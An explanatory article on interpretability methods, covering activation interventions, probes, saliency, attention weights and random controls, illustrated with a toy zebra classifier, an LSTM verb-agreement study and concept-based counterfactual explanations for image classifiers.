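# Using activation-level interventions to find which input features a network detected and used

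## What changing an activation can show about what a network noticed

In an activation-level intervention, a researcher changes some of the numbers inside a neural network while it processes an input, and observes what happens to the output. Researchers use this method, among other things, to explain mistakes. They take an input that the network gets wrong, look for a small internal change that produces the right answer, and check which internal quantities had to go up or down. Suppose a network labels a zebra as a dog, and the label becomes "zebra" when a researcher increases a quantity that normally tracks stripes. The network may have missed the stripes, but the successful correction doesn't establish that, and a network with three internal units is enough to show why.

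### Layers, activations and features

A neural network computes in stages called layers, each made up of units. A unit combines numbers from the layer below, using weights fixed by training, and outputs a single number, its activation. The list of one layer's activations is a vector h.

A feature is a property of the input, such as stripes, that the network may represent somewhere in these numbers. Single units often respond to several unrelated properties, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, so researchers often look for directions instead of one unit per feature. A direction is a fixed pattern across many activations. To measure how much of the pattern h contains, researchers multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. To strengthen the feature, they add a multiple of the pattern to h. The example below gives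 each feature its own unit only to keep the arithmetic short.

Cutting a network at a chosen layer splits it into two parts. The lower part b turns the input x into activations, h = b(x), and the upper part t turns those activations into an answer, so the whole network computes t(b(x)). *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* (Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2022) splits image classifiers this way. One of its examples is a zebra that a classifier mistook for an African hunting dog, an animal with a blotchy coat.

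A toy version goes like this. The photograph shows a zebra with faint stripes, standing in dappled shade. Write x for the contrast of the stripes, on a scale from 0 to 1. The stripes unit computes h₁ = ReLU(2x − 1), where ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. Here x = 0.4, so 2x − 1 = −0.2 and h₁ = 0. The shade sets off the spots unit, h₂ = 1.0, and there is some grass, h₃ = 0.5. The upper part computes a zebra-minus-dog score,

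s = 3h₁ − 2.5h₂ + 0h₃,

and outputs "zebra" if s is positive and "dog" if it is negative. For this photograph s = −2.5, so the output is "dog".

### The smallest change that gives the right answer

A corrective change is a vector d for which t(b(x) + d) is the right answer. Many vectors satisfy this, including very large ones, so the smallest is the useful one. An activation counts as insufficient if d raises it and excessive if d lowers it.

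"Smallest" needs a measure of size, and the two usual ones behave differently. One can add up the absolute values of the entries of d (the L1 norm), or add up their squares (the squared L2 norm). In the toy network the score has to rise by 2.5 to reach the tie point, s = 0. Raising h₁ buys 3 points of score per unit of change, lowering h₂ buys 2.5, and moving h₃ buys nothing. Under absolute values it pays to spend everything at the best rate, so the answer is to raise h₁ by 2.5/3 = 0.83 and leave the rest alone. Under squares, large single changes are expensive and the change spreads out. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, give the closed formula for a linear score with weights w:

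d = −(s / ‖w‖²) w.

With w = (3, −2.5, 0), ‖w‖² is 15.25 and d comes out as (+0.49, −0.41, 0).

| Unit | Activation | Weight in the score | Sparsest change | Least-squares change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes, h₁ | 0 | +3 | +0.83 | +0.49 |
| Spots, h₂ | 1.0 | −2.5 | 0 | −0.41 |
| Grass, h₃ | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neither label wins at the tie point, so in practice one makes the change slightly larger. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply it by 1.02, which here would put h₁ at 0.85 and s at +0.05. *Optimized Instance Alteration for Explaining and Assessing Robustness of Classifiers* (2026), which corrects misclassifications by altering the input itself, requires a fixed margin beyond the boundary.

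The upper part of a real network is rarely linear, and when it isn't, no formula gives d. *DeepFool* approximates the network as linear at the current point, takes the step given by the linear formula, and repeats until the label flips. The total change is not guaranteed to be the smallest possible. Abid and colleagues use gradient descent to search for a change that makes the right label likely. They penalise both the absolute values and the Euclidean length, and restrict the change to combinations of directions for named concepts.

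The diagnosis depends on how we measure the size of a change. The sparsest change gives "too little stripes", while the least-squares change gives "too little stripes and too much spots". Both are correct answers to slightly different questions, and we can't tell from the network which question to ask.

The units of measurement matter too. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) showed this for changes to inputs rather than activations in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, undergraduate grade average and entrance-exam score, then looked for the smallest change to a student's inputs that would bring the prediction to the mean. When they measured distance as the sum of squared changes, with race held at a legal value, the nearest alternative for a student with a grade average of 3.1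 and an exam score of 39 had a grade average of 1.5 and an exam score of 38.4. For another student, the alternative had a grade average of −1.6. After they divided each squared change by that variable's spread in the data, the first student's alternative became 3.0 and 34.0. Absolute changes, similarly rescaled, gave 3.1 and 34.0, which left the grade average unchanged.

The same thing happens with activations. If the spots unit ordinarily ranges twice as widely as the stripes unit, and we measure changes relative to those ranges, then switching spots off counts as a change of 0.5 and raising stripes counts as a change of 0.83. The sparsest correction now removes the spots and leaves the stripes unchanged.

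Wachter and colleagues point out that a counterfactual that leaves a person's race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant to the decision. Likewise, the original sparsest change leaves the spots unit at 1.0, although that unit is the only reason the score is negative.

### In the image, encoded, used

"Did the network notice the stripes?" combines three questions. Does the input contain the feature? Do the activations encode it, meaning that it could be recovered from them, whether or not the network relies on it? And does the network use it, meaning that it has a causal effect on the output in ordinary operation?

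The toy network processes stripes, grass and spots differently. The image contains stripes, but the cut layer doesn't encode them, since h₁ is zero for every contrast up to 0.5. h₃ encodes the grass in the image, but the upper part gives h₃ zero weight, so changing it can't change the score. The spots unit is active and the network uses it, since setting it to zero would raise the score from −2.5 to 0.

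The sparsest corrective change shows that the upper part of the network would respond to stripes if the lower part delivered them. Solving 2x − 1 = 0.83 gives x = 0.917, so stripes of that contrast would have produced the activation that the change put in by hand. In a large network there may be no such input, in which case the corrected state is an off-distribution activation.

The smallest corrective change doesn't show whether the animal in the photograph had stripes. A second photograph, identical except that the animal has no stripes (x = 0), gives the same activations (0, 1.0, 0.5), the same score of −2.5, and the same smallest corrective change of +0.83 on h₁. If a photograph of an actual hunting dog happened to give those activations, the same change would turn a right answer into a wrong one. Nothing computed from h can distinguish these cases. To say that the network missed the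 stripes, one has to know from another source, such as the picture itself, that the animal had them.

Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) borrow two terms from neuroscience in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*. A unit's receptive field is what it responds to in the input, and its projective field is its effect on the output. A corrective change to an activation measures the projective field, while learning about the receptive field requires varying the input.

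In *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (2026), Gemou, Gamba and colleagues kept the representations fixed and swapped only the classifier on top. Accuracy hardly changed, but the counterfactuals did, which shows that they depend on the upper part of the network. The same thing happens in the toy network when we reduce the weight on stripes from 3 to 0.5. The network still classifies the photograph as "dog" with the same score, but the sparsest correction now lowers spots by 1.0. Stripes drop out of the explanation even though the lower part, which determines whether they are detected, hasn't changed.

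Whether a feature counts as "encoded" depends on where one reads the network and with what. Just before the ReLU, the stripes unit holds −0.2 for the faintly striped zebra and −1 for the animal without stripes, so a reader placed there could tell them apart. After the ReLU, both values are 0 and the difference is lost. A sufficiently powerful reader can recover almost anything that the network hasn't destroyed. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) shows that, under a mild assumption, a language model's internal representations of a sentence hold just as much information about a grammatical property as the sentence itself. Saying that a layer encodes a feature is therefore informative only if the reader is simple.

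What a network encodes can differ from what it uses, in practice as well as in toy examples. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and keeps one vector per patch, to count black shapes on a grid. It reached 100 per cent accuracy. At each layer, they trained simple classifiers to read the count from the vectors. They also used activation patching at each layer, copying vectors from a run on one image into a run on another to see whether the answer changed to match the first image.

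In the final layers, the classifiers predicted the count with more than 90 per cent accuracy from the vectors of patches containing shapes, yet copying those vectors into a run on another image left the answer unchanged. In the middle layers, the same patches gave only a rough estimate of the count, but copying one from a two-shape image into a run on a one-shape image changed the answer from 1 to 2. A search for a corrective change among the final-layer patch vectors would probably find none, even though the correct count is easy to read there. Huang and Chang tested one small network on synthetic images, and the pattern held across the 20 image pairs they tried.

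Philosophers have argued over the same distinction. According to *Representation in large language models* (2025), Harding (2023) counts an activation pattern as a representation only if the system uses the information in it and the pattern can misrepresent. A stripes unit with zero activation on a picture of a striped animal would be a natural example of misrepresentation. The second requirement is controversial, and the 2025 paper drops it on the ground that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves.

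### What gradients give for the same photograph

Most people would try a saliency map before an intervention. A saliency map is a picture that scores each part of the input by its influence on the output. The basic version, gradient saliency, uses the slope of the output with respect to each input value, which is a linear approximation of the network around that input. In the zebra example, raising the stripe contrast slightly still leaves h₁ at zero, so the slope is zero and the stripes get zero saliency.

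We can also rate the internal units with activation-times-gradient, which multiplies each activation by the slope of the score with respect to it, h_j · ∂s/∂h_j. Spots get 1.0 × (−2.5) = −2.5, stripes get 0 × 3 = 0, and grass gets 0.5 × 0 = 0.

Stripes and grass therefore receive the same score for different reasons. The stripes unit is inactive but would affect the prediction if it were active, while the grass unit is active but has no effect. The corrective change is useful here mainly because it distinguishes the two. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) explains that attribution methods in general, by construction, highlight only features present in the input, so they cannot directly show that an absent feature contributed to a prediction. Integrated gradients, SHAP, Grad-CAM and attribution patching are related to these two measures but more elaborate.

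The gradient itself does show that the upper part would respond to stripes, since the slope of the score with respect to h₁ is 3. Multiplying by the activation hides this. When the upper part is linear, the least-squares corrective change is just this internal gradient, rescaled. The intervention adds information when the upper part is not linear, because the slope at one point may then be a poor guide to the effect of a change of 0.83, and running the network shows that effect directly.

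### Two meanings of "attended to"

Attention weights are a further source of confusion in transformers, the architecture behind most current language models and many vision models. At each position, the attention mechanism computes weights that sum to one over the other positions, and uses them to form a weighted sum of the vectors stored there. These weights are easy to extract and plot, and it is natural to read a high weight on the zebra's flank as "the network attended to the stripes".

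In the ordinary sense, attending to something implies that one's answer depends on it, but an attention weight doesn't guarantee that. If a transformer placed a weight of 0.9 on the flank patch, and the vector stored there had a stripes entry of 0, the stripes would contribute 0.9 × 0 = 0. The weight determines how much of the stored vector gets through, not what the vector holds or what later layers do with it. To test whether the answer depends on the patch, one has to change the patch or its activations and see whether the answer changes.

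In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) measured both the structure of attention maps and the effect of masking image patches in models that answer questions about images. Over 3,090 pooled examples, the number of separate regions in the attention map had a correlation of 0.001 with whether the answer was correct. Yet masking the 30 per cent of patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points in LLaVA and 11.3 in PaliGemma. So the models relied on what was in those patches, but a focused attention map did not indicate a correct answer.

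Individual cases show a similar pattern. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) describes an Audi logo altered to have five rings. Qwen2.5-VL-7B placed strong attention on all five in its final layer but answered "4". Conversely, *Where To Look?* (2026) found image positions that strongly affected the output but did not consistently lie on the object the question was about. From here on, "attention weight" means the number inside the transformer, and "reliance" means causal dependence.

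### Probes, sparse autoencoders and random controls

A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, trained to read a property from activations. The simple classifiers in the counting experiment were probes. An accurate probe shows that the property is encoded, provided the probe isn't computing the property itself. A standard check is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and see how much worse it does. A probe for grass would be very accurate on the toy network, but we would learn nothing from it about how the network decides between zebra and dog.

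Showing that a network uses what it encodes requires an intervention. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) looks for a functional encoding, its term for one the model relies on, by removing the encoding and checking whether performance falls on a task that needs it. If performance falls, and the removal took out nothing else, the model was using the encoding. Unchanged performance is weaker evidence that the model wasn't using it because, as Barez and colleagues point out, a redundant copy may preserve the behaviour. Removing an activation also tests something different from correcting it. In the zebra run, deleting h₁ changes nothing because it was already zero, but raising it changes the answer.

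Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder doesn't need a property chosen in advance. It is a second network that converts a layer's activations into a much longer list with only a few non-zero entries, then reconstructs the original activations from that list. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the total size of the entries. Researchers then try to name each entry by looking at the inputs that activate it. The entries are often easier to interpret than the network's own units, but *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) notes that neither good reconstruction nor interpretability guarantees that an entry has any causal role, so an entry named "stripes" needs the same tests as the stripes unit.

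The last tool, a random control, repeats the intervention along random directions or on random units to check whether any disturbance of that size would have changed the answer. This is a real concern in the three-unit network, where a random change of the same length as the sparsest correction flips the answer about one time in nine if negative activations are allowed. It is less of a concern in large layers, because random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular to any given direction. In Qwen3-4B, *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the cosine between its random directions and the direction under test stayed within about 0.02 of zero.

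A control should at least match the length of the change being tested. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) goes further, comparing directions computed from pairs of contrasting examples with three controls: random directions of equal length, directions recomputed after shuffling the examples' labels, and directions scaled to disrupt unrelated prompts equally. The real directions shifted behaviour by an average of 0.124 on the paper's scale, while the shifts from all three controls were near zero.

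Comparison with a single random direction is weak evidence either way, because that direction may affect the outcome by chance. In one experiment on the language model OLMo, *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) found that its random direction moved the measured outcome by −6.6 percentage points at one strength and −7.8 at double that strength. The tested direction still beat it by 23.7 and 33.9 points when pushing the outcome up. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses five random vectors of matched length and subtracts their effect from that of the tested direction before interpreting the result.

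## Correcting subject–verb agreement errors in a recurrent language model

Grammar suits corrective experiments because the right answer is usually clear and often depends on a single property of the sentence. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) studied a language model that sometimes chose the wrong form of a verb. They trained probes to find where in the sentence the model stopped representing the subject correctly, then used probes to change its activations partway through the sentence. The model then made fewer mistakes, so they concluded that it had been using the information the probes detected. The conclusion is plausible, but the experiment lacks a necessary control.

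### A test with misleading nouns

In English, a present-tense verb agrees in number with its subject, as in "the label fades" and "the labels fade". A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so researchers can stop a sentence just before the verb and check whether the right form gets a higher probability than the wrong one. Nouns between the subject and the verb make the choice harder. In "the labels on the bottle fade", a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun, "bottle", would choose "fades". Giulianelli and colleagues call such a misleading noun an attractor.

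The 410 test sentences all have at least three words between subject and verb. Forty-one are originals, and the other 369 are "nonce" versions, nine for each original, with words replaced by random ones of the same grammatical type. These versions are grammatical but meaningless, so the model can't rely on which verb forms usually go with which nouns.

The model, which Gulordava and colleagues had trained on Wikipedia, is an LSTM (long short-term memory network) with two layers of 650 hidden units. It processes a sentence one word at a time. At each word, every unit updates a memory cell c and then outputs an activation h:

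new c = f × (old c) + i × (candidate)

h = o × tanh(new c)

The candidate is new content computed from the current word and the layer's previous output. Each gate is a number between 0 and 1. The forget gate f sets how much old content the unit keeps, the input gate i sets how much new content it adds, and the output gate o sets how much it passes on. To predict the correct verb in "the labels on the bottle fade", the network has to store "plural" at "labels" and keep it past "bottle".

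### Where the network lost the number

Giulianelli and colleagues ran the LSTM on 1,000 sentences and recorded the memory cell c, h and the three gates in each layer. They trained ten probes, one per recorded quantity, to predict whether the main verb was singular or plural. Then they tested the probes separately on sentences where the network chose the right verb form and sentences where it chose the wrong one. The probe on the upper layer's memory cell had an average accuracy across word positions of 0.91 when the network was right and 0.65 when it was wrong, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The probe on the lower layer's memory cell averaged 0.76 when the network was right and 0.58 when it was wrong.

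An average doesn't show when the number information was lost, so Giulianelli and colleagues also trained a separate probe for each word position, on sentences with an attractor three words after the subject. In the sentences that the network got wrong, accuracy was already lower at the subject and the next word, before the attractor appeared. After the attractor, it fell below chance, which means that the probe tended to predict the opposite number, presumably the attractor's. Giulianelli and colleagues interpret this drop as the number information having disappeared, but in that case the probe would score about 50 per cent on a two-way choice.

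### The change to the activations

Giulianelli and colleagues intervened at the subject because accuracy was low there. They trained four probes, one for h and one for c in each layer. They stopped the LSTM at the subject and compared each probe's prediction with the correct grammatical number. They then moved the activations a small step in the direction that reduced the probe's error, and let the LSTM read the rest of the sentence normally.

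For a logistic probe we can write the change down. The probe's probability of "plural" is p = σ(w·h + b), where w holds its weights, b is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Let y be 1 if the correct number is plural and 0 if it is singular. The usual error measure is

L = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p).

Its slope with respect to z = w·h + b is p − y, and z changes with h at the rate w, so the gradient with respect to the activations is (p − y)w. Moving down this gradient with a step size of 0.5, the value that Giulianelli and colleagues used, gives

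h′ = h + 0.5(y − p)w.

The same formula applies to c, with that probe's weights. Suppose the subject is plural but the probe gives plural a probability of only 0.2, so the change is 0.4w. If the squared length of w is 4, z rises by 1.6, from −1.39 to 0.21, and the probability of plural rises to 0.55. If the probe had started at 0.95, the change would have been only 0.025w. The intervention therefore barely changes a state when the probe already gives the correct grammatical number a high probability.

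This looks like the closed formula in *DeepFool*, except that w holds the weights of the probe instead of the weights of the network's own score. The procedure doesn't take into account which verb the LSTM would choose, so it doesn't find the smallest change that corrects the verb, and correcting the probe's prediction isn't guaranteed to correct the verb at all.

The verb comes several words later, so the change also has to last until then. If a change in the memory cell doesn't affect the gates, the network multiplies it by the forget gate's value at each new word. With a forget gate of 0.95, 77 per cent of the change remains after five words, compared with 3 per cent for a gate of 0.5. Probes applied later in the sentence still identified grammatical number more accurately after the intervention, and for some components the improvement grew. The improvement also appeared in the gates,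 which the intervention had not changed directly.

### How many errors it removed

Accuracy rose from 78.1 to 85.4 per cent on the original sentences and from 70.7 to 75.6 per cent on the nonce sentences. The counts below are calculated from these percentages and the sizes of the two sets.

| Sentences | Total | Errors before | Errors after | Net share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 41 | 9 | 6 | One third |
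| Nonce | 369 | 108 | 90 | One sixth |

The larger percentage gain therefore comes from a net change of three sentences. If only three answers changed between right and wrong, they would all change in the same direction by chance one time in four. The net gain of 18 nonce sentences is better evidence, although the 369 nonce sentences are variants of the same 41 sentences and so aren't independent trials. Giulianelli and colleagues don't report how many right answers the intervention made wrong. They chose the step size by trial and error and don't mention using a separate set of sentences to do so.

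Most of the errors remained. A stronger intervention might have corrected more of them, or the model may have gone wrong after the subject in those sentences.

### Did the model use what the probes read?

Giulianelli and colleagues take the improvement as evidence that their probes had found features that the LSTM uses, rather than patterns that happen to correlate with the labels. The intervention relied on the correct answer, so it can't fix a sentence unless someone already knows the right grammatical number. This doesn't make the result circular, because the answer only determined the direction and size of the change along w. If the LSTM's later processing had been insensitive to w, this change would not have helped.

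The more serious problem is that they report no random control. They compared the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, with and without the intervention on a small set of sentences and found no strong difference. This shows that the intervention did little general damage, but a push of the same size in another direction might have helped just as much. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) uses random vectors of matched length as a control, and these would work here if the correct answer also determined the sign of each push.

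A disturbance unrelated to grammatical number would make some right answers wrong as well as correct some wrong ones. The LSTM started with 261 right answers and 108 wrong ones on the nonce sentences, so such a disturbance would probably lower accuracy, unless the scores for the singular and plural verb forms were much closer together in the wrong answers.

In at least one of these errors, the model gave the two verb forms nearly equal probability. For "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", Giulianelli and colleagues report log-probabilities before the intervention of −5.70 for the wrong form, "suggest", and −5.75 for the right one. If these are natural logarithms, the wrong form was about 6 per cent more likely. After the intervention, the right form was about twice as likely as the wrong one.

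Random changes to a model's activations can correct some of its errors. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested three language models on factual questions that each had first answered wrongly but then answered correctly in at least one of five further attempts. Pushing the activations along a direction for "unknown" corrected 11, 3 and 3 per cent of the answers. Random directions with the same side effect on unrelated text corrected 6, 6 and 9 per cent. The sets were small, with 33 to 71 questions per model, and the "unknown" direction was meant to make models abstain rather than answer correctly. But without the random directions for comparison, the 11 per cent might have looked like recovered knowledge.

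### Good probes can give poor directions for intervention

Suppose one unit holds the subject's number plus some background noise, and a second unit holds only the noise. The best probe subtracts the second unit from the first, because this cancels the noise. Moving the activations along the probe's weights raises the first unit and lowers the second, although the second holds no information about number.

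Sadeghi and Becker measured the consequences by comparing directions ranging from those adjusted for noise in this way to the mean difference, which is the average activation with a concept minus the average without it. The best probes for truthfulness and sentiment separated held-out examples almost perfectly. But for truthfulness, pushing along the best probe's direction had only 21 to 64 per cent of the effect of pushing along the mean difference when side effects were equal. For sentiment, the two directions worked about equally well.

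Some probe directions have no effect at all. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain how this happens with linear regression probes. Take the principal components of the activations, which are directions along which they vary independently. The weight that the probe puts on each one is

weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n),

where n is the number of examples and λ is a penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, a component with a variance of 0.0001 and an accidental covariance of 0.001 gets a weight of 10, while one with a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 gets only 0.5. Setting λ/n to 0.1 changes these weights to 0.01 and 0.45.

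Emneby and colleagues tested this on people's birth years in the language model Llama-2-7B. They replaced one person's activation along the probe's direction with another person's, and checked whether the predicted decade changed to match. With the unpenalised probe, the squared error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. With a penalised probe, whose λ was chosen for its intervention effect, the error fell to 7.1. The problem doesn't always show up in accuracy on held-out data. In a small transformer, the unpenalised probe predicted held-out examples about ten times more accurately than the penalised one, but intervening with it had almost no effect on the output.

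Their theory doesn't cover logistic probes. It is also more relevant to failed corrections than to successful ones, since changing activations along a direction the LSTM didn't use would not have changed its verbs. When a probe-based correction fails, the model may still use the feature along another direction. This possibility also matters for the near-perfect probes in a later medical triage study.

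The effect of a direction also depends on the sentence. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) found that, across four language models, probe directions had only 37.6 per cent more capacity to move the output than random ones. As long as the text stayed fluent, about 94.5 per cent of the probability that an intervention added went to words already in the top 2.5 per cent. Agreement is a favourable case because both forms of a verb are often plausible continuations.

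### Changing number without changing anything else

A successful correction may also have changed something besides the intended feature. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured this for subject–verb agreement in the language model BERT, using separate probes to check the edited activations. Completeness measures how fully the probe's reading of the subject's number shifts to the new value. Selectivity measures how little the reading of another property changes, here the number of a non-subject noun just before the verb. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two.

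In BERT's final layer, three methods that follow a probe's gradient had completeness between 0.73 and 0.89 but selectivity of only 0.37 to 0.40. AlterRep, which moves activations across the boundary of linear probes, had completeness of 1.00 and selectivity of 0.72. The gradient methods did better than AlterRep in layers 1 to 9, and no method was reliable in every layer.

These gradient methods used nonlinear probes. The gradient of a logistic probe always points along w, so the 2018 intervention may have more in common with AlterRep. The 2018 intervention also took place before the LSTM had read the attractor, so it can't have overwritten the attractor's number. It could have changed other information about the subject, but Giulianelli and colleagues did not check for this.

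The problem persists in a larger model, Llama-3-8B. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) reports reliability of 0.42 and 0.47 for two probe-gradient methods on agreement sentences, though one of them reached 1.0 on some other grammatical tests. The paper's own method, which reached 0.87 on the agreement sentences, uses no probe and follows the gradient of the difference between the model's scores for the two verb forms. But at the final layer this gradient is just the difference between the two verbs' output weights, so a large enough push along it will change the verb regardless of what the model had encoded. The method is therefore a weak test of whether the model uses grammatical number, even though it controls the output well.

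An intervention can change a model's output without correcting it. *Decodability is Not Causality* removed sparse-autoencoder features from Gemma-2-9B that mattered both to a truth probe and to the model's answer. Removing them flipped up to 27 per cent of true/false answers, against 6 per cent for features that mattered only to the probe and 1 per cent for random features. In a sample of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "true" to "false" and only 4 changed the other way, and accuracy did not improve.

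### What was wrong in the LSTM

In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) tested the LSTM more directly by setting units in the same pretrained network to zero one at a time. Only two units, both in the upper layer, consistently reduced accuracy on the difficult cases to around chance when removed. Removing unit 776 reduced accuracy from 92.0 to 48.0 per cent in sentences like "the boys near the car greet the guy". Removing unit 988 reduced it from 87.2 to 54.2 per cent when the subject was singular and the attractor plural. So the LSTM does use number information stored in its upper layer, as Giulianelli and colleagues had inferred, although their probes' directions need not match these two units.

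Lakretz and colleagues also found ten units that track the number of the most recent noun, whether or not it is the subject. They trained a probe at the subject on all units except 776 and 988, and it gave the wrong number after the attractor. This probably explains the below-chance scores in the 2018 experiment. To confirm that these short-range units matter in easy sentences, they compared removing them with removing 1,000 random sets of units of the same size. The 2018 intervention lacked this kind of control.

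They found that the two long-range units almost always held the right number, even when the network chose the wrong verb. Of their findings, this is the hardest to reconcile with the 2018 diagnosis. The observation was qualitative, and they suggest that the short-range units may have interfered, but it offers a second explanation for the successful corrections. The push after the subject may have repaired a number that the LSTM had encoded badly, or it may have strengthened a correct signal enough to outweigh the attractor's. Either would raise accuracy, and so could a push that acted through a pathway the network doesn't normally use. Recording units 776 and 988 before and after the push, on the sentences that the intervention corrected, would help distinguish these explanations.

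## Adding missing concepts to misclassified images

Giulianelli and colleagues knew in advance which property to correct, because verb agreement depends on grammatical number. The property to correct is rarely so obvious for a misclassified photograph. In their slides, Abid and colleagues show a photograph of a zebra that a classifier labels "African crocodile" with 78 per cent probability. Their method, conceptual counterfactual explanations (CCE), searches a list of named concepts for a combination whose addition or removal would make the right label more likely. For this photograph, the scores are −0.79 for "water" and +0.43 for "field". The classifier apparently relied on the background, and Abid and colleagues suggest training it on zebras in more varied surroundings. Stripes are not among the concepts shown, so the example gives no evidence that the network missed them.

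### Learning a direction for each concept

To learn a direction for stripes, Abid and colleagues collect 100 images with stripes and 100 without, and run them through the lower part b of the network. They then train a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that separates two groups with the widest possible gap, to tell the two sets of activations apart. The concept vector c has length 1 and is perpendicular to the boundary, pointing towards the striped examples. For an image with activations h, the signed distance from the boundary is

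m = c·h + φ,

where φ is a constant from training. If m is positive, the SVM classifies the image as striped. The SVM is therefore a probe, and CCE uses its direction to change activations, much as the 2018 experiment did with grammatical number.

The list began with 170 concepts, covering objects such as mirrors, settings such as snow, textures such as stripes, and image qualities such as blurriness. Abid and colleagues dropped "awning" and "mouse", whose SVMs scored below 70 per cent on held-out images, leaving 168. They read the activations from the penultimate layer of ResNet-18, an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

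Concept vectors come from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), which used them to measure a network's sensitivity rather than to correct its mistakes. Its concept sensitivity score is the slope of the output for class k as the activations move along the concept vector:

S = lim (ε → 0) [t_k(h + εc) − t_k(h)] / ε.

This is gradient saliency for a concept instead of a pixel. To describe a whole class, researchers calculate the share of its images for which S is positive. They then compare that share with the shares obtained with random vectors, as *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes.

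### The search and its bounds

A push of length 1 might be enormous for one concept and negligible for another. Abid and colleagues therefore find d_max, the largest distance m among the images used to learn the concept, and multiply the vector by it: c̃ = d_max c. Adding one unit of "redness" then means adding as much redness as the reddest example had. The search chooses a weight w for each concept by minimising

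L(y, t(b(x) + Σ w_i c̃_i)) + α Σ|w_i| + β‖w‖,

with α = 0.1 and β = 0.01. L is the cross-entropy, which here is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right label y. The penalties keep the changes few and small. They can also stop the search at a point where the right label has become more likely but still isn't the top answer.

Two bounds restrict each weight. If the SVM finds the concept already present, the search may not add it, and if the SVM finds it absent, the search may not remove it:

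- upper bound: 0 if m > 0, otherwise (d_max − m) / d_max
- lower bound: 0 if m < 0, otherwise (d_min − m) / d_max

Here d_min is the smallest distance among the examples. (The paper prints d_min as the divisor of the lower bound, but that would make the bound positive, and the derivation gives d_max.) If d_max is 2 and d_min is −2, an image with m = −0.5 can have a weight between 0 and 1.25, and an image with m = 0.5 can have a weight between −1.25 and 0. After each gradient descent step, the algorithm moves any weight outside its bounds to the nearest permitted value.

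An example with dogs shows why the bounds matter. Abid and colleagues trained a classifier on 50 images of dogs with water and 50 of dogs with a bed, so that it relied on both. They then examined dogs it misclassified, including one in water and one with a bed. A simpler version of the method, which tries one concept at a time without bounds, gave both "water" and "bed" as explanations for every image. But adding water isn't a sensible explanation when the dog is already in water. With the bounds, the score for "water" dropped for the dog in water, and the score for "bed" dropped for the dog with a bed.

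The SVM classifies activations rather than the photograph itself, though, so the bounds treat a concept as "already present" only if the network encodes it. If a dog stands in muddy water that the network doesn't encode as water, m is negative and the search may add water, just as it may if the dog is on a lawn.

### Planting a shortcut and looking for it

Testing CCE requires mistakes with a known cause. Abid and colleagues created some by training classifiers on sets of 750 photographs of cats, dogs, bears, birds and elephants. In each of 20 scenarios, one class always appeared with a particular concept, such as dogs with snow. The classifiers relied on these concepts. In the snow scenario, accuracy on dogs was 76 per cent with snow and 12 per cent without. For each scenario, they then took 50 misclassified images of the class without the concept and checked whether CCE ranked that concept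 among its top three.

| Method | Planted concept in top three | Median rank, averaged over scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| CCE, all concepts together | 0.95 | 1.85 |
| CCE, one concept at a time | 0.91 | 2.00 |
| CoCoX | 0.73 | 4.63 |
| CCE on a control model | 0.04 | 32.3 |
| Random choice | 0.02 | 82.65 |
| Concept sensitivity score | 0.003 | 76.5 |

The method also found weaker shortcuts. Accuracy on elephants was only ten percentage points lower without buildings, but "building" was among the top three concepts for all 50 images. In a separate test, Abid and colleagues varied the share of the class's training images that contained the planted concept. CCE usually found the concept once that share reached about 20 per cent.

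The control model was trained on the same five classes without a planted shortcut. Its individual results for the 20 scenarios average 0.07, slightly more than the 0.04 in the paper's summary. Two scenarios account for most of that average: "water" reached the top three for 66 per cent of the bird images, and "horse" did for 50 per cent of the dog images. The control model may have picked up these associations from ordinary photographs, so a high-ranking concept can reflect a shortcut that nobody planted.

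CoCoX, an earlier method by Akula, Wang and Zhu (2020), looks for a "fault line", which *CX-ToM* (2021) describes as the smallest set of concepts that must be removed from the predicted class and added from the alternative class to change the prediction. It also works on activations, at the network's last convolutional layer. Abid and colleagues couldn't find the algorithm in the published code, so they wrote their own version, with a different optimiser and without separate concept lists for each class. The figure of 0.73 may therefore understate the original method's performance.

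The comparison with the concept sensitivity score is even less fair. Abid and colleagues note that its designers didn't intend it for single images, since the usual procedure keeps only the sign of each image's score and aggregates over a class. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) instead proposes pushing the activations a finite distance along the concept vector and measuring the change in the output. Unlike the original score, which measures a slope, this gives useful scores for individual images, and the paper attributes the improvement to nonlinearity in the later layers.

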